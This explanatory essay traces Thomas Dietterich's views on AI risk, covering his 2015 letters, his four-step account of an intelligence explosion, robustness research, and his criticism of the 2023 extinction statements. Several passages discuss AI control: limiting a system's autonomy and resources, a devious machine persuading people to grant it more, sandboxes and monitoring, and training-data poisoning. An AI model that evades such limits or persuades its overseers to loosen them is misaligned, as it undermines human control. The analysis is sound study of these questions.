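# Thomas Dietterich's views on AI risk, 2015–2025

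## What did Dietterich argue about AI risk in 2014 and 2015?

Thomas G. Dietterich is an American computer scientist, an emeritus professor at Oregon State University and a pioneer of machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which systems learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. In 2015 he was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field. He had also served on the society's 2008–09 panel on long-term AI futures, led by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research. Since the mid-2010s Dietterich has argued that the AI risks most worth working on are errors, attacks and misuse in systems that people actually use. He has been much less concerned about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. He laid out this position in a few short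 pieces and interviews in 2014 and 2015.

AI caused public alarm in 2014 and 2015. In October 2014 the entrepreneur Elon Musk said that with AI "we are summoning the demon", and in December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", as City AM's *There is nothing to fear from the rise of artificial intelligence* recounted. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had just published a book on superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task.

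Dietterich had discussed AI risk before either remark, in April 2014, with the charity evaluator GiveWell. GiveWell's notes, *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), are in the interviewer's words, not his. His short-term worry was crime: malware that mutates or imitates a bank's customers, bots that spread false stories to move share prices, and automated insider trading, which he thought might already be happening. He also discussed autonomous weapons. He was not sure that AI researchers were good judges of any of this. He said the developers of jet propulsion may have been in no better position to foresee whether their engines would break the land speed record or power bombers. He thought the AAAI panel had been interesting but had not produced many concrete results.

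### The January letter

Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) replied to the alarm about AI in *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, published in late January as the AAAI met in Austin. They began with everyday AI, such as route planners and speech recognition, and treated the fear of superintelligent machines as one of the anxieties that new technology naturally brings. They listed three risks that needed more work: programming errors, cyberattacks, and the "Sorcerer's Apprentice", their name for a machine that does harm by obeying an order literally. They included runaway superintelligence in the third risk, as another case of people instructing a machine badly. A LessWrong thread, now titled *(misleading title removed)*, reproduces the central passages.

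Then came the line that people remembered. AI doomsday scenarios, they wrote, "belong more in the realm of science fiction than science fact".

Dietterich used a similar phrase in an Oregon State University press release around the same time, but there he applied it to machines that become self-aware and try to exterminate people. "The biggest risk is that those algorithms may not always work," he said. The extermination scenario is easier to argue against than the concern held by the people who worried most about superintelligence. They generally feared a very capable machine with the wrong goal, and thought that self-awareness and malice had little to do with the danger.

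Many of those people wrote on LessWrong, where the poster who started the thread accused Dietterich and Horvitz of playing down existential risk. The poster argued that they had not engaged with the idea that superintelligence makes a machine qualitatively harder to control. They had proposed a system that knows what most people would find reasonable and notices when it has misunderstood its task, but the poster objected that building one was itself an unsolved problem, far beyond the state of the art. The poster suspected that they did not believe in superintelligence and instead pictured an endless series of slightly better Siris.

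Another user objected that the quotation stopped in the middle of a paragraph. Immediately after the science-fiction line, Dietterich and Horvitz began a sentence with "However" and conceded that there was still "a great deal of work" to do. A little further on, they wrote that nobody should put AI in control of potentially dangerous systems without a high degree of assurance that it would behave safely. The poster added the missing text and dropped the original title, but saw nothing inaccurate in quoting what Dietterich and Horvitz had written.

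The restored text supports the letter less than its defender hoped. Dietterich and Horvitz were referring to work on society's "growing reliance on AI systems", so the complaint that they had skipped the hard part about superintelligence still stood. The guess about their private beliefs was weaker. According to GiveWell's notes on the 2014 conversation, Dietterich declined to rule out a runaway improvement in machine intelligence, and most AI researchers thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, was possible.

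A third commenter pointed to a different open letter, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk. Dietterich and Horvitz were its second and third signatories. Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, called research on making AI robust and beneficial "both important and timely". According to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, the letter's other signatories included Hawking, Musk, Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of unchecked AI development. The signatories' agreement was real but limited, because the research they wanted ranged from economics and law to computer security and formal methods, and a person could support all of it while thinking extinction very unlikely. Dietterich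 also welcomed Musk's gift of $10 million to the institute, from which he later received a grant and which he later criticised.

### The October viewpoint

Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) revised the January letter for the October issue of *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, under the title *Rise of Concerns about AI*. They kept much of the wording but removed the line about science fiction without explanation. In its place, they wrote that computer scientists must continue to investigate the loss of control of machine intelligence "via any pathway", even if they judge the risks to be very small and far in the future. They also asked for deeper study of "even temporary losses of control", and for new safety practices if that study found significant risk.

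They also wrote that an autonomous system running without careful oversight or failsafes "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks" if it had access to machines that synthesise biologically active molecules, a large part of the financial markets or large weapons systems. This is the most useful addition in the piece because it separates the question of control from the question of how intelligent machines will become.

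The order of priorities did not change. "More importantly", they went on, researchers should concentrate on near-term risks, of which they now counted five.

The first risk is bugs, which have already killed people and caused large financial losses in ordinary software. Engineers manage them in autopilots and spacecraft through careful testing. Machine learning makes bugs harder to manage, because no programmer writes out the behaviour that a system learns and the system will meet situations nobody foresaw. Dietterich and Horvitz proposed a second process that monitors the learning system, checks its actions against the designer's intentions, and intervenes or raises an alarm.

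AI creates new openings for cyberattacks. An attacker who tampers with a system's training data, or with the preferences and trade-offs in its model of what is desirable, can change what the system does. Dietterich argued that people should be confident AI can survive large-scale attacks before they let it make high-stakes decisions.

The *Sorcerer's Apprentice* risk is named after the tale of an apprentice who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. For example, a passenger might tell a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and the car might endanger everyone on the road. A safe system must work out what the passenger means and know when to stop and "ask for directions".

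The risk of *shared autonomy* arises when control passes quickly between a person and a machine. Misunderstandings as pilots took over from autopilots have led to airline accidents. A pilot who has not been watching closely does not know the situation in detail and makes bad decisions. The January letter also contained this passage but had not listed shared autonomy as a separate risk.

*Socioeconomic impacts* were new. Dietterich and Horvitz thought automation was at least partly responsible for the growing gap between output per person and median wages. Unlike the other four risks, this one needs no malfunction, attack or misunderstanding, because machines can do exactly what their owners want and still leave many people worse off. For that reason, they left it largely to economists and policymakers.

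Press coverage reflected the difference between the two pieces. In January, The Irish Times covered Horvitz's views in *Microsoft research chief says AI 'will not end human race'*. After the October viewpoint, the newspaper's *Where artificial intelligence currently stands* highlighted programming errors, cyberattacks and automation that nobody can override.

### The case against an accidental intelligence explosion

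In October, Dietterich and Horvitz expressed more doubt about an intelligence explosion than appears in the January passages. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems design better AI systems, which do the same in turn, so capability rises very fast. The two wrote that such a process "runs counter to our current understandings" of the limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning. They acknowledged that nobody had explored the possibility deeply in formal work, and that self-design might still bring "significant jumps in competencies".

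Dietterich had been working towards this argument since at least 2014, when he told GiveWell that most intelligent systems could not run indefinitely because their memories fill up, and that very few researchers were studying how a machine should forget. His example was CALO, a personal assistant he had worked on, which the US military's research agency, DARPA, funded in the 2000s. It ran for about a week before it filled its disks. Some of its researchers later developed Siri, which posed no danger of runaway growth.

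This is a weak argument against an intelligence explosion. Engineers have steadily raised the limits on disk space. More importantly, a series of improving machines doesn't require any one of them to run for long, because each can build its successor and then stop.

The next version of the argument has room for that possibility. Dietterich (2015), in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, an essay for the website Edge, mocked the picture of AI as a kind of "Smartonium" that blows up when enough of it collects in one place. An explosion would not happen by accident, he argued. Someone would have to build a system that could carry out four steps, over and over:

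1. It runs experiments on the world, since pure reasoning extends knowledge only in special cases such as mathematics and parts of physics.
2. Through those experiments it discovers new simplifying structure, which lets it sidestep calculations that would otherwise take impossibly long.
3. It uses the discoveries to design and build new computing devices and algorithms.
4. It grants those creations autonomy and resources, so that they can do the same and produce still more powerful offspring.

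Dietterich thought experimentation and automated design were already feasible. He knew of no system that had done the last step, which he thought was the only dangerous one. He expected nearly all the offspring to fail, as new devices and programs usually do, but argued that with enough attempts "we cannot rule out the possibility of an intelligence explosion".

He then asked where people could break the chain. Important shortcuts probably remained to be found, he argued, since few computer scientists or electrical engineers would claim that their research had reached its limits. Rules on the automated design of algorithms would be difficult to enforce. The remaining options were to limit a system's autonomy and its resources. To the objection that a devious machine could talk people into giving it more, he replied that this made great science fiction but that "in practice it is easy to limit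 the resources" of a new system, as engineers do every day when they test things.

The essay is more careful than the viewpoint that followed. In it, Dietterich treated complexity theory as an obstacle that a system would have to overcome repeatedly, but he declined to assume that the obstacle would hold.

### The argument against the evidence of 2026

The comparisons with 2026 that follow are not Dietterich's own. The first concerns a difficulty that already existed in 2015. Dietterich wrote that virtually all interesting inference problems are NP-hard, so the computation needed to solve them grows exponentially with their size. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but exponential growth is a further assumption. NP-hardness also concerns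 exact solutions to the worst cases, not how much work a typical case needs or how good an approximate answer a machine can get with little computation. People face the same mathematics and still prove theorems and design chips. The theory does not limit machines to the human level, or to just above it.

In October 2026, a machine found the kind of structure that Dietterich had in mind. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gave faster algorithms for two classic problems. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about *n*² steps. APSP is the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of *n* points, which takes about *n*³ steps by the standard method. After decades without a real improvement, computer scientists had adopted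 the hypotheses that these exponents were the best possible, and had used them to argue that many other problems were hard too. The new algorithms showed that both hypotheses were false.

An internal research model at the AI company Anthropic found the algorithm. An employee had asked it to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that rely on the difficulty of a related problem, but it produced the new algorithm instead, in a session of 16 million output tokens with no human input. The two authors, who had tried similar approaches without success, then simplified and extended the result.

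Both problems reduce to computing selected entries in the product of two long, thin tables of numbers. Computing each entry separately repeats work, and multiplying the whole tables produces many unneeded entries. The new method shares intermediate results among the selected entries. Karingula and Lovett (2026) gave an especially clear version in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* on 14 October, with help from a swarm of AI agents. In their basic rule, each entry is the sum of six products from a common pool, minus one product of its own. The pool holds 6^*k* products and is used for *k* · 6^(*k*−1) entries, which is 6/*k* pool products per entry, so sharing increases with *k*.

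The discovery is deep, but it saves very little time. The exponents fell from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. For a list of a billion numbers, the first reduction gives a speed-up of *n*^0.0008, or less than 2 per cent, before counting any overhead in the new method. Neither problem is NP-hard, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams report no gain for CNF-SAT, the standard NP-hard problem of satisfying a logical formula. The case shows that a machine can now find structure that specialists missed for decades, which Dietterich's second step requires. It does not show that machines will keep making such discoveries or that the discoveries will make hard problems quick to solve. It is still a reason not to read too much into worst-case hardness, because a model proved an important theorem and Dietterich had given theorem proving as an example of an intractable problem.

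His third step has changed more. In 2015 he wrote that virtually no existing AI systems were designing algorithms or computing devices. The best evidence on how much this has changed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a non-profit evaluation that drew on internal company data. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the speed-up, and METR had seen no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop it from growing.

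Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret that evidence. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

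Doubling the speed is far from an intelligence explosion, but it is still the kind of feedback loop that Dietterich and Horvitz thought complexity theory counted against, and the limits that theory describes have not prevented it. Dietterich was right to stress the need for experiments, but that need slows AI research less than most fields. An experiment in AI research is usually a computer program, so a model can write and run it without a laboratory, as long as there is enough computing power.

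Dietterich's view of the economics has held up worse. In 2014 he told GiveWell that there might be no strong incentive to develop AGI, because the money was mostly in tasks that machines do better than people, not in tasks that people already do well. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) puts revenue growth at frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised eightfold in early 2026. Growth has since slowed, but customers are still paying heavily for general-purpose systems that write and program, which people do well. Dietterich's reasoning left out wages. A machine that only matches a person is worth buying if it costs less than the person's wages, and one general model can do the work of many specialised tools. Revenue from today's systems gives companies ample reason to try to build AGI, though it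 does not prove that AGI would be profitable.

The same incentive affects the fourth step, where Dietterich placed his hopes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes sandboxes, blocking safeguards and several layers of monitoring. Less than a month earlier, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company was ending internet access during frontier model training after a series of incidents. Limiting a system's resources is therefore possible but not easy. The comparison with an engineer at a test bench also leaves out how much usefulness these limits can remove. A new device on a bench loses little by being cut off from the world, but an AI agent is valuable largely because it can use tools, networks and other people's data, so each restriction makes it less useful to the company that must impose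 it. Dietterich ended his essay with the rule that people must not grant autonomy to systems they do not understand and cannot control. That rule holds even if the limits are hard to set, but following it requires someone willing to accept a less useful system.

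## What did he think should be done to make AI safe?

Dietterich set out his programme for safer AI in his AAAI presidential address in February 2016 and published an updated version the following year as *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017). In it, he observed that progress in vision, speech and game playing was encouraging companies and governments to use AI where a mistake can kill people or cause enormous losses, as in self-driving cars, surgery, share trading, power grids and weapons. He thought the technology was not yet robust enough for such work, meaning that people could not rely on it to stay safe and useful despite errors, attacks and unforeseen conditions.

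He said these systems need to be robust to five things: mistakes by their operators, badly specified goals, cyberattacks, errors in their models of the world, and things those models leave out. The list overlaps with the five risks in the 2015 viewpoint, but he devoted the address to errors and omissions in models.

### Why no model is complete

Dietterich argued that every AI system has to act on an incomplete model of the world, because nobody can list all the conditions an action depends on or all its consequences. For example, a car needs fuel and a charged battery to start, but it also won't start if there is a potato in the tail pipe. Even if a complete model were possible, it would be a bad idea for a system that learns. The error rate rises with the complexity of the model and falls with the amount of training data, so a model of everything would need an impossible amount of data.

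An AI system faces two kinds of ignorance. *Known unknowns* are uncertain facts that it represents and can reason about, such as the distance to the car in front. *Unknown unknowns* are things its model leaves out, which might include a sofa falling off a lorry. Dietterich collected eight ideas from AI research for handling them, four for each kind.

All four methods for known unknowns involve planning against an imaginary opponent. *Robust optimisation* means seeking the best decision when the opponent can change the numbers in a problem, within a fixed limit. *Regularisation* penalises complex models so that a learning system does not simply memorise its training data. *Risk-sensitive objectives* give more weight to bad outcomes, and *robust inference* means seeking conclusions that hold across a range of plausible probabilities.

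For unknown unknowns, he suggested detecting model failures before they do harm, and using causal models, which carry over to new situations better than correlations do. He also suggested using portfolios of different methods and expanding the model with more knowledge. There was encouraging evidence for portfolios from SATzilla, a program that chooses among several solvers for logic problems. It solved 92 per cent of one collection within the time limit, while the best single solver solved 80 per cent. But a logic solver can check whether it has found a solution, and Dietterich acknowledged that combinations of learned models lack this advantage.

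### Planning for bad outcomes

Most planning methods look for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest average reward. But a policy with a high average can still sometimes end in disaster. Dietterich pointed out that a conservation plan might score well even though the species dies out in a quarter of cases.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) looks only at the bad cases. At level α, it is the mean of the worst α share of outcomes. If *V* is the total reward and *q* is the value that *V* falls below with probability α, then for a smooth distribution:

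CVaR_α(*V*) = E[*V* | *V* ≤ *q*]

In Dietterich's example α was 0.1, so CVaR was the average reward over the worst tenth of outcomes. Under one policy that average was 3.06. Under the policy with the highest CVaR it was 3.94, but that policy earned significantly less reward in the good cases.

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, proved that this kind of caution protects against a faulty model as well as bad luck. They imagined an opponent who multiplies the model's probability for each step by some factor. The altered numbers must still be valid probabilities, and the product of the multipliers along any complete sequence of events must be at most η. They showed that the average result against the most damaging such opponent is exactly the CVaR at level α = 1/η.

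Suppose a policy has ten equally likely outcomes and η is 10. The opponent can make any outcome up to ten times as likely, so it does the most harm by raising the worst outcome from a 10 per cent chance to a certainty. The average is then the mean of the worst tenth, or CVaR at level 0.1. If η is 2, the opponent doubles the chance of the five worst outcomes, and the average becomes the mean of the worst half. Maximising CVaR is therefore the same as preparing for a model that understates the probability of any outcome by up to a factor of η.

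However, the opponent can only multiply the probabilities in the model, so an event that the model leaves out keeps a probability of zero no matter how large the budget is. CVaR therefore does not protect against unknown unknowns.

Finding the most cautious policy is also harder than Chow and colleagues believed. Hau, Delage and colleagues showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) that the algorithm Chow's team had published with their proof can miss the best policy, however finely it divides up the levels of risk. A planner has to commit to a policy before the opponent moves, but the algorithm in effect lets the planner respond to the opponent's move, so it can return a value that no real policy achieves. The algorithm still works for evaluating a policy already chosen, and the equivalence that Dietterich cited is unaffected.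 But other researchers had already built on the faulty part, including in motion planning for automated vehicles.

Chow and colleagues had also thought that one run of their algorithm would give the best policy for every level of caution. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) gives a small counterexample, in which a policy would have to take three different actions at the same point to be best at levels 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

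### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Dietterich's own research in this period was mostly about detecting when a system is given something outside its training. His example came from ecology, where scientists judge the health of streams by the insects that live in them, and experts have to identify every specimen. His team at Oregon State trained a vision system on images of 54 groups of stoneflies, caddisflies and mayflies, and it did well on new images of the same groups.

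Real samples from a stream also contain leaves, twigs and other creatures. The standard training method divides all possible images among the 54 groups, so the system would label every twig as an insect. The researchers tried rejecting any image that the classifier labelled with low confidence. When they set the threshold so that both error rates were equal, the system rejected more than 20 per cent of the familiar insects and accepted more than 20 per cent of the novel objects. Dietterich called this error rate unacceptably high.

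One cause was that the group had started with black-and-white images, because tests showed that these were enough to tell the known insects apart. Colour turned out to be very useful for spotting unfamiliar ones, and Dietterich (2017), in the slides *Robust Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that a system should use all of its features when it looks for anomalies.

The group then put a separate anomaly detector in front of the classifier. The detector scores how unusual each input is and passes on only those that score below a threshold. In one test, the researchers trained a detector on the letters A and B and then showed it the whole alphabet. It did better than a method based on the classifier's confidence, but to miss fewer than 5 per cent of the new letters, it had to reject 50 per cent of the As and Bs. At that rate, a self-driving car would be safe but useless, because it would pull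 over for half of the ordinary objects on the road.

More training data did not necessarily help. In one experiment, a standard learning method given more data became more confident that examples of new classes belonged to classes it had been trained on (Kumar, *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*, Future of Life Institute, 2016, later updated). A neural network had a similar problem.

The same page describes a partial solution from 2018. Nobody can collect labelled examples of every unfamiliar object, or "alien", but a fleet of cars can collect a large unlabelled sample of whatever is on the road. If aliens make up a tenth of that sample, the other nine-tenths of its anomaly scores come from familiar objects. The researchers already know how familiar objects score, so they can subtract that share from the overall distribution and estimate how aliens score. They can then set a threshold that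 catches, say, 99 per cent of aliens with high probability.

The guarantee holds only if the share of aliens is not underestimated and the sample resembles what the system will encounter later. Those conditions are hard to meet when the concern is things nobody foresaw. The guarantee also covers missed aliens but not false alarms, which were the main problem in the letter test.

Even with a perfect alarm, a system still has to choose how to respond. Dietterich's rule of thumb was that "removing energy from the system is a good idea", as when a car slows down and pulls over. But he noted that braking on an icy road because the car can't identify a blanket of snow could itself cause a crash.

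### The benchmark with Hendrycks

A system can also fail on familiar objects when the picture is poor. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built a standard test for this in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Dan Hendrycks, then at the University of California, Berkeley, later organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk. The two took photographs from ImageNet, a widely used collection for testing image recognition, and spoiled them in 15 ways, including noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy compression, each at five strengths. They asked researchers not to train on the spoiled images, because the test was meant to measure how networks cope with damage they were not trained on.

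Hendrycks and Dietterich scored each network's errors on damaged photographs against those of AlexNet, an influential early network, which they set at 100. ResNet-50, a later network, scored 76.7. It was also more accurate on clean photographs, with an error rate of 23.9 per cent against AlexNet's 43.5, so they also measured how much *extra* error the damage caused. On that measure ResNet-50 scored 105, slightly worse than AlexNet. Years of work had made networks more accurate without making them any better at withstanding damage, and the two researchers concluded that "our 'superhuman' classifiers are decidedly subhuman."

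A second test used short sequences in which an image changes very slightly from frame to frame. When the image's size changed, a smaller ResNet classified consecutive frames differently 15.6 per cent of the time.

Training on images redrawn in various artistic styles lowered ResNet-50's overall error score from 76.7 to 69.3. Larger versions of newer designs did better still, including ResNeXt-101, which scored 62.2 overall and about 80 on the measure of extra error. So at least part of the improvement came from making networks bigger, which was not one of Dietterich's eight ideas.

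The benchmark became popular and drew criticism. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a review of how researchers turn broad aims into narrow measures, quotes later work arguing that such tests underestimate robustness in many but not all applications. That is plausible, since few cameras encounter all 15 kinds of image damage. The review also criticizes the recommendation to measure robustness for coming without advice on how to improve it. This is harsh, because Hendrycks and Dietterich tested several ways to improve it.

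### High-reliability organisations

In 2018 Dietterich turned to the people who operate AI. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, began with an argument about accidents. After the failure at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Charles Perrow claimed that catastrophic accidents are unavoidable in sufficiently complex systems. Other researchers responded by studying nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and power grids that had avoided them. They found that these high-reliability organisations had five attributes in common:

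- **Preoccupation with failure.** Staff assume that the system can fail in ways they have not yet seen. They study near misses, and treat a lack of failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough.
- **Reluctance to simplify.** The organisation employs people with different kinds of expertise, who can offer competing explanations of an event.
- **Sensitivity to operations.** A small group always keeps a detailed picture of what is going on.
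- **Commitment to resilience.** Teams practise improvising when something surprises them.
- **Loose structure.** Anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations, and decisions go to whoever knows most about the problem.

Dietterich argued that people and AI should together form a high-reliability organisation, so an AI system should watch for anomalies in its own behaviour, its surroundings and the human team. He also argued that nobody should deploy AI where the organisation around it cannot be highly reliable. He wanted the AI to monitor that organisation for complacency, overconfidence and even "hubris", and to have the power to halt operations.

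His main example for the second lesson was face recognition. At 15 public events, the technology used by the South Wales police correctly identified 234 people with outstanding warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms. Dietterich called this a false alarm rate of 91.3 per cent, which is the share of alarms that were false, not the share of innocent passers-by who were flagged. He thought a police force could manage this with careful procedures, such as having a person check every match, but an officer with a body camera, facing someone who may be armed, has no time to do that.

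The example works well because it directs attention away from the software's accuracy. An error rate that is tolerable in a control room can be deadly on the street. The rule is harder to apply to a general-purpose product, whose maker does not choose which organisations use it. And if Perrow was right, some systems are too complex for any organisation to run safely. Dietterich took the more hopeful side of that dispute but did not show that it was correct.

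An undated set of slides gives his view of how far the methods had come. Dietterich, in *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*, graded AI on its own and AI working with people:

| Task | AI alone | People and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of the situation | A | C |
| Detecting anomalies and near misses | B | C |
| Explaining them | D | D |
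| Improvising solutions | F | D |

Adding people improved only the last grade. Dietterich blamed poor interfaces and communication for the C in keeping track of the situation. In one of his cases, an autopilot had been compensating for ice without the pilots' knowledge, and the plane crashed after it handed back control.

Given these grades, the third lesson seems premature. A machine that is poor at explaining anomalies may not be able to judge well when the people it works with are showing hubris. Stopping can also be dangerous, as in Dietterich's example of the icy road.

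### Autonomous weapons

Dietterich became more willing to support a ban on autonomous weapons. According to GiveWell's notes, he thought in 2014 that autonomous drones might follow the rules of engagement more consistently than human-operated drones, but that criminals or enemies could get hold of them. Stuart Russell and other prominent researchers wanted AI scientists to press for a ban. The notes record doubts about a ban because violations could be difficult to detect and even invasive inspections might not work.

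While Dietterich was president of the AAAI, it invited a speaker to argue for a ban on fully autonomous weapons at its January 2015 conference. Speaking for Human Rights Watch, Goose (2015) argued in *Remarks to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence* that these weapons would be a new method of warfare, not just a new type of weapon. That July, AI and robotics researchers published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". It gathered more than 20,000 signatures, according to Vardi's *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons*.

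By the time his address was published in 2017, Dietterich supported a treaty banning autonomous weapons. He feared that these weapons would make battles too fast for commanders to follow, and that one flaw, copied across a whole robot force, could be devastating. He wrote that nobody should use them until there were strong guarantees for the robot and its human team together, and that a ban would be "a safer course for humanity to follow".

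These positions differ slightly, because the demand for guarantees would allow the weapons once engineers could provide those guarantees. He also did not return to his doubts about enforcement, though the problem remains. A lethal robot may differ from a harmless one by only a few lines of code, which an army could add after an inspection, according to an article in Communications of the ACM. United Nations talks on a treaty began in 2014. *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that more than a dozen countries are developing advanced versions of the weapons and that some forces already use them in combat.

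### Robustness and the wrong goal

People who worried about extinction thought Dietterich's research was worth funding. The Future of Life Institute recommended a $200,000 grant for his work on anomaly detection, from a programme funded by Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project. The institute also helped fund the benchmark with Hendrycks. In 2016 Dietterich and his colleague Alan Fern spoke at a colloquium run by MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded.

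*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) later set out a research agenda aimed directly at preventing human extinction. It includes topics close to Dietterich's, such as machines that report their confidence accurately and hand over control safely, and cites his early work on hierarchical learning. Critch and Krueger thought that solutions to today's safety problems could help with more powerful systems if they generalised, but could create "a false sense of security" if they did not.

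Dietterich's methods mostly help a system pursue its goal reliably, but his critics worried mainly about the goal itself. Optimizing conditional value at risk (CVaR) improves the worst outcomes as the reward function measures them. If the reward leaves out something people care about, a cautious planner will protect the wrong quantity. An anomaly detector gives no warning when a system pursues a bad goal in familiar surroundings. Robustness could even make matters worse, because a machine with the wrong goal does less harm if it breaks down easily.

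Dietterich called misspecified goals "a particularly serious form of human error", but then set them aside. In the interview on Kumar's page, he said that the big risk in AI is "that we build the wrong system", and that HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, had only done what its programmers told it to do. In the address, he also argued more generally that optimisation is not robust because it assumes that the objective is correct, whereas evolution produces organisms that survive without optimising any stated objective. This argument is close to his critics' concern, but four of his eight ideas are still forms of optimisation.

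Some of his proposals would help if an AI system were given the wrong goal. His grant project aimed to build systems that put avoiding unsafe outcomes ahead of pursuing their goals, and that ask people for help when unsure. Such a system would do less damage with a badly written goal, provided somebody had specified "unsafe" correctly. High-reliability organisations could also catch bad goals by studying near misses.

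Both depend on people remaining in charge. In his slides on these organisations, Dietterich wrote that even very powerful AI systems will have a human team around them that decides their goals, how much autonomy they have and when to trust them. He stated this as a premise without arguing for it, though critics who feared losing control of superintelligence doubted it.

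## Why did he object to the extinction warnings of 2023 and 2024?

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The signatories worried about propaganda, lost jobs and machines that might one day replace people. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hendrycks, who had built the image benchmark with Dietterich, organised the statement. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It proposed no specific measures, so people who disagreed about a pause could still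 sign.

Dietterich criticised both documents in a round-table discussion that AIhub (2023), a site that explains AI research to the public, published in July.

### Distraction from nearer threats

Dietterich agreed with the linguist Emily Bender and other critics that talk of extinction was "a distraction and a diversion" from more immediate threats. He was thinking of deepfakes and of social engineering, in which an attacker tricks people instead of breaking into their machines. He thought engineers could keep hardening their software, but that protecting the human mind was much harder. Someone he knew received a call from people who claimed to have kidnapped her daughter, and she talked to a synthetic version of her daughter. It took about an hour to establish that there had been no kidnapping.

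He also admitted that researchers should have expected machines able to pass for human in conversation to immediately bring deepfakes and new cyberattacks, and he was "just stunned that it didn't occur to me until it happened". He was being a little hard on himself, since in 2014 he had told GiveWell about malware that imitates a bank's customers and bots that spread false stories. Still, the admission weakens his case, because if a leading researcher could miss a threat this close, it is not very reassuring that researchers see no clear path to a much larger one.

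Many others made the distraction argument. Noema published a version about distracting regulators and researchers as well as the public. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) put more urgent harms first, especially because researchers have limited resources.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the argument on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in style.

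The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their ratings for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12, although the second increase was no longer significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses. If people had only a fixed amount of worry, these ratings should have fallen. People thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

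One result did favour Dietterich. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference just missed statistical significance after correction. The effect did not reappear in the third and largest experiment.

Extinction headlines therefore probably don't make ordinary readers care less about deepfakes, at least not straight away. But Dietterich's complaint was partly about researchers, who he said needed to "think really hard as a community" about the new threats. Hoes and Gilardi did not measure whether a grant for one problem takes money from another, or whether news stories about extinction displace stories about fraud, and Dietterich offered no evidence that either happens.

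Extinction may still be a poor subject for anyone who wants the public to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They wrote that campaigns about existential risk had not produced sustained mobilisation. Ten months later, extinction risk reached a mass audience. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), an online panic broke out after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, posted a resignation message and millions of people learned that leading researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10 or 20 per cent, or higher. It is now harder to argue that the public will not engage with the idea, though a week of panic is not a lasting movement.

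### Can anyone assess the risk?

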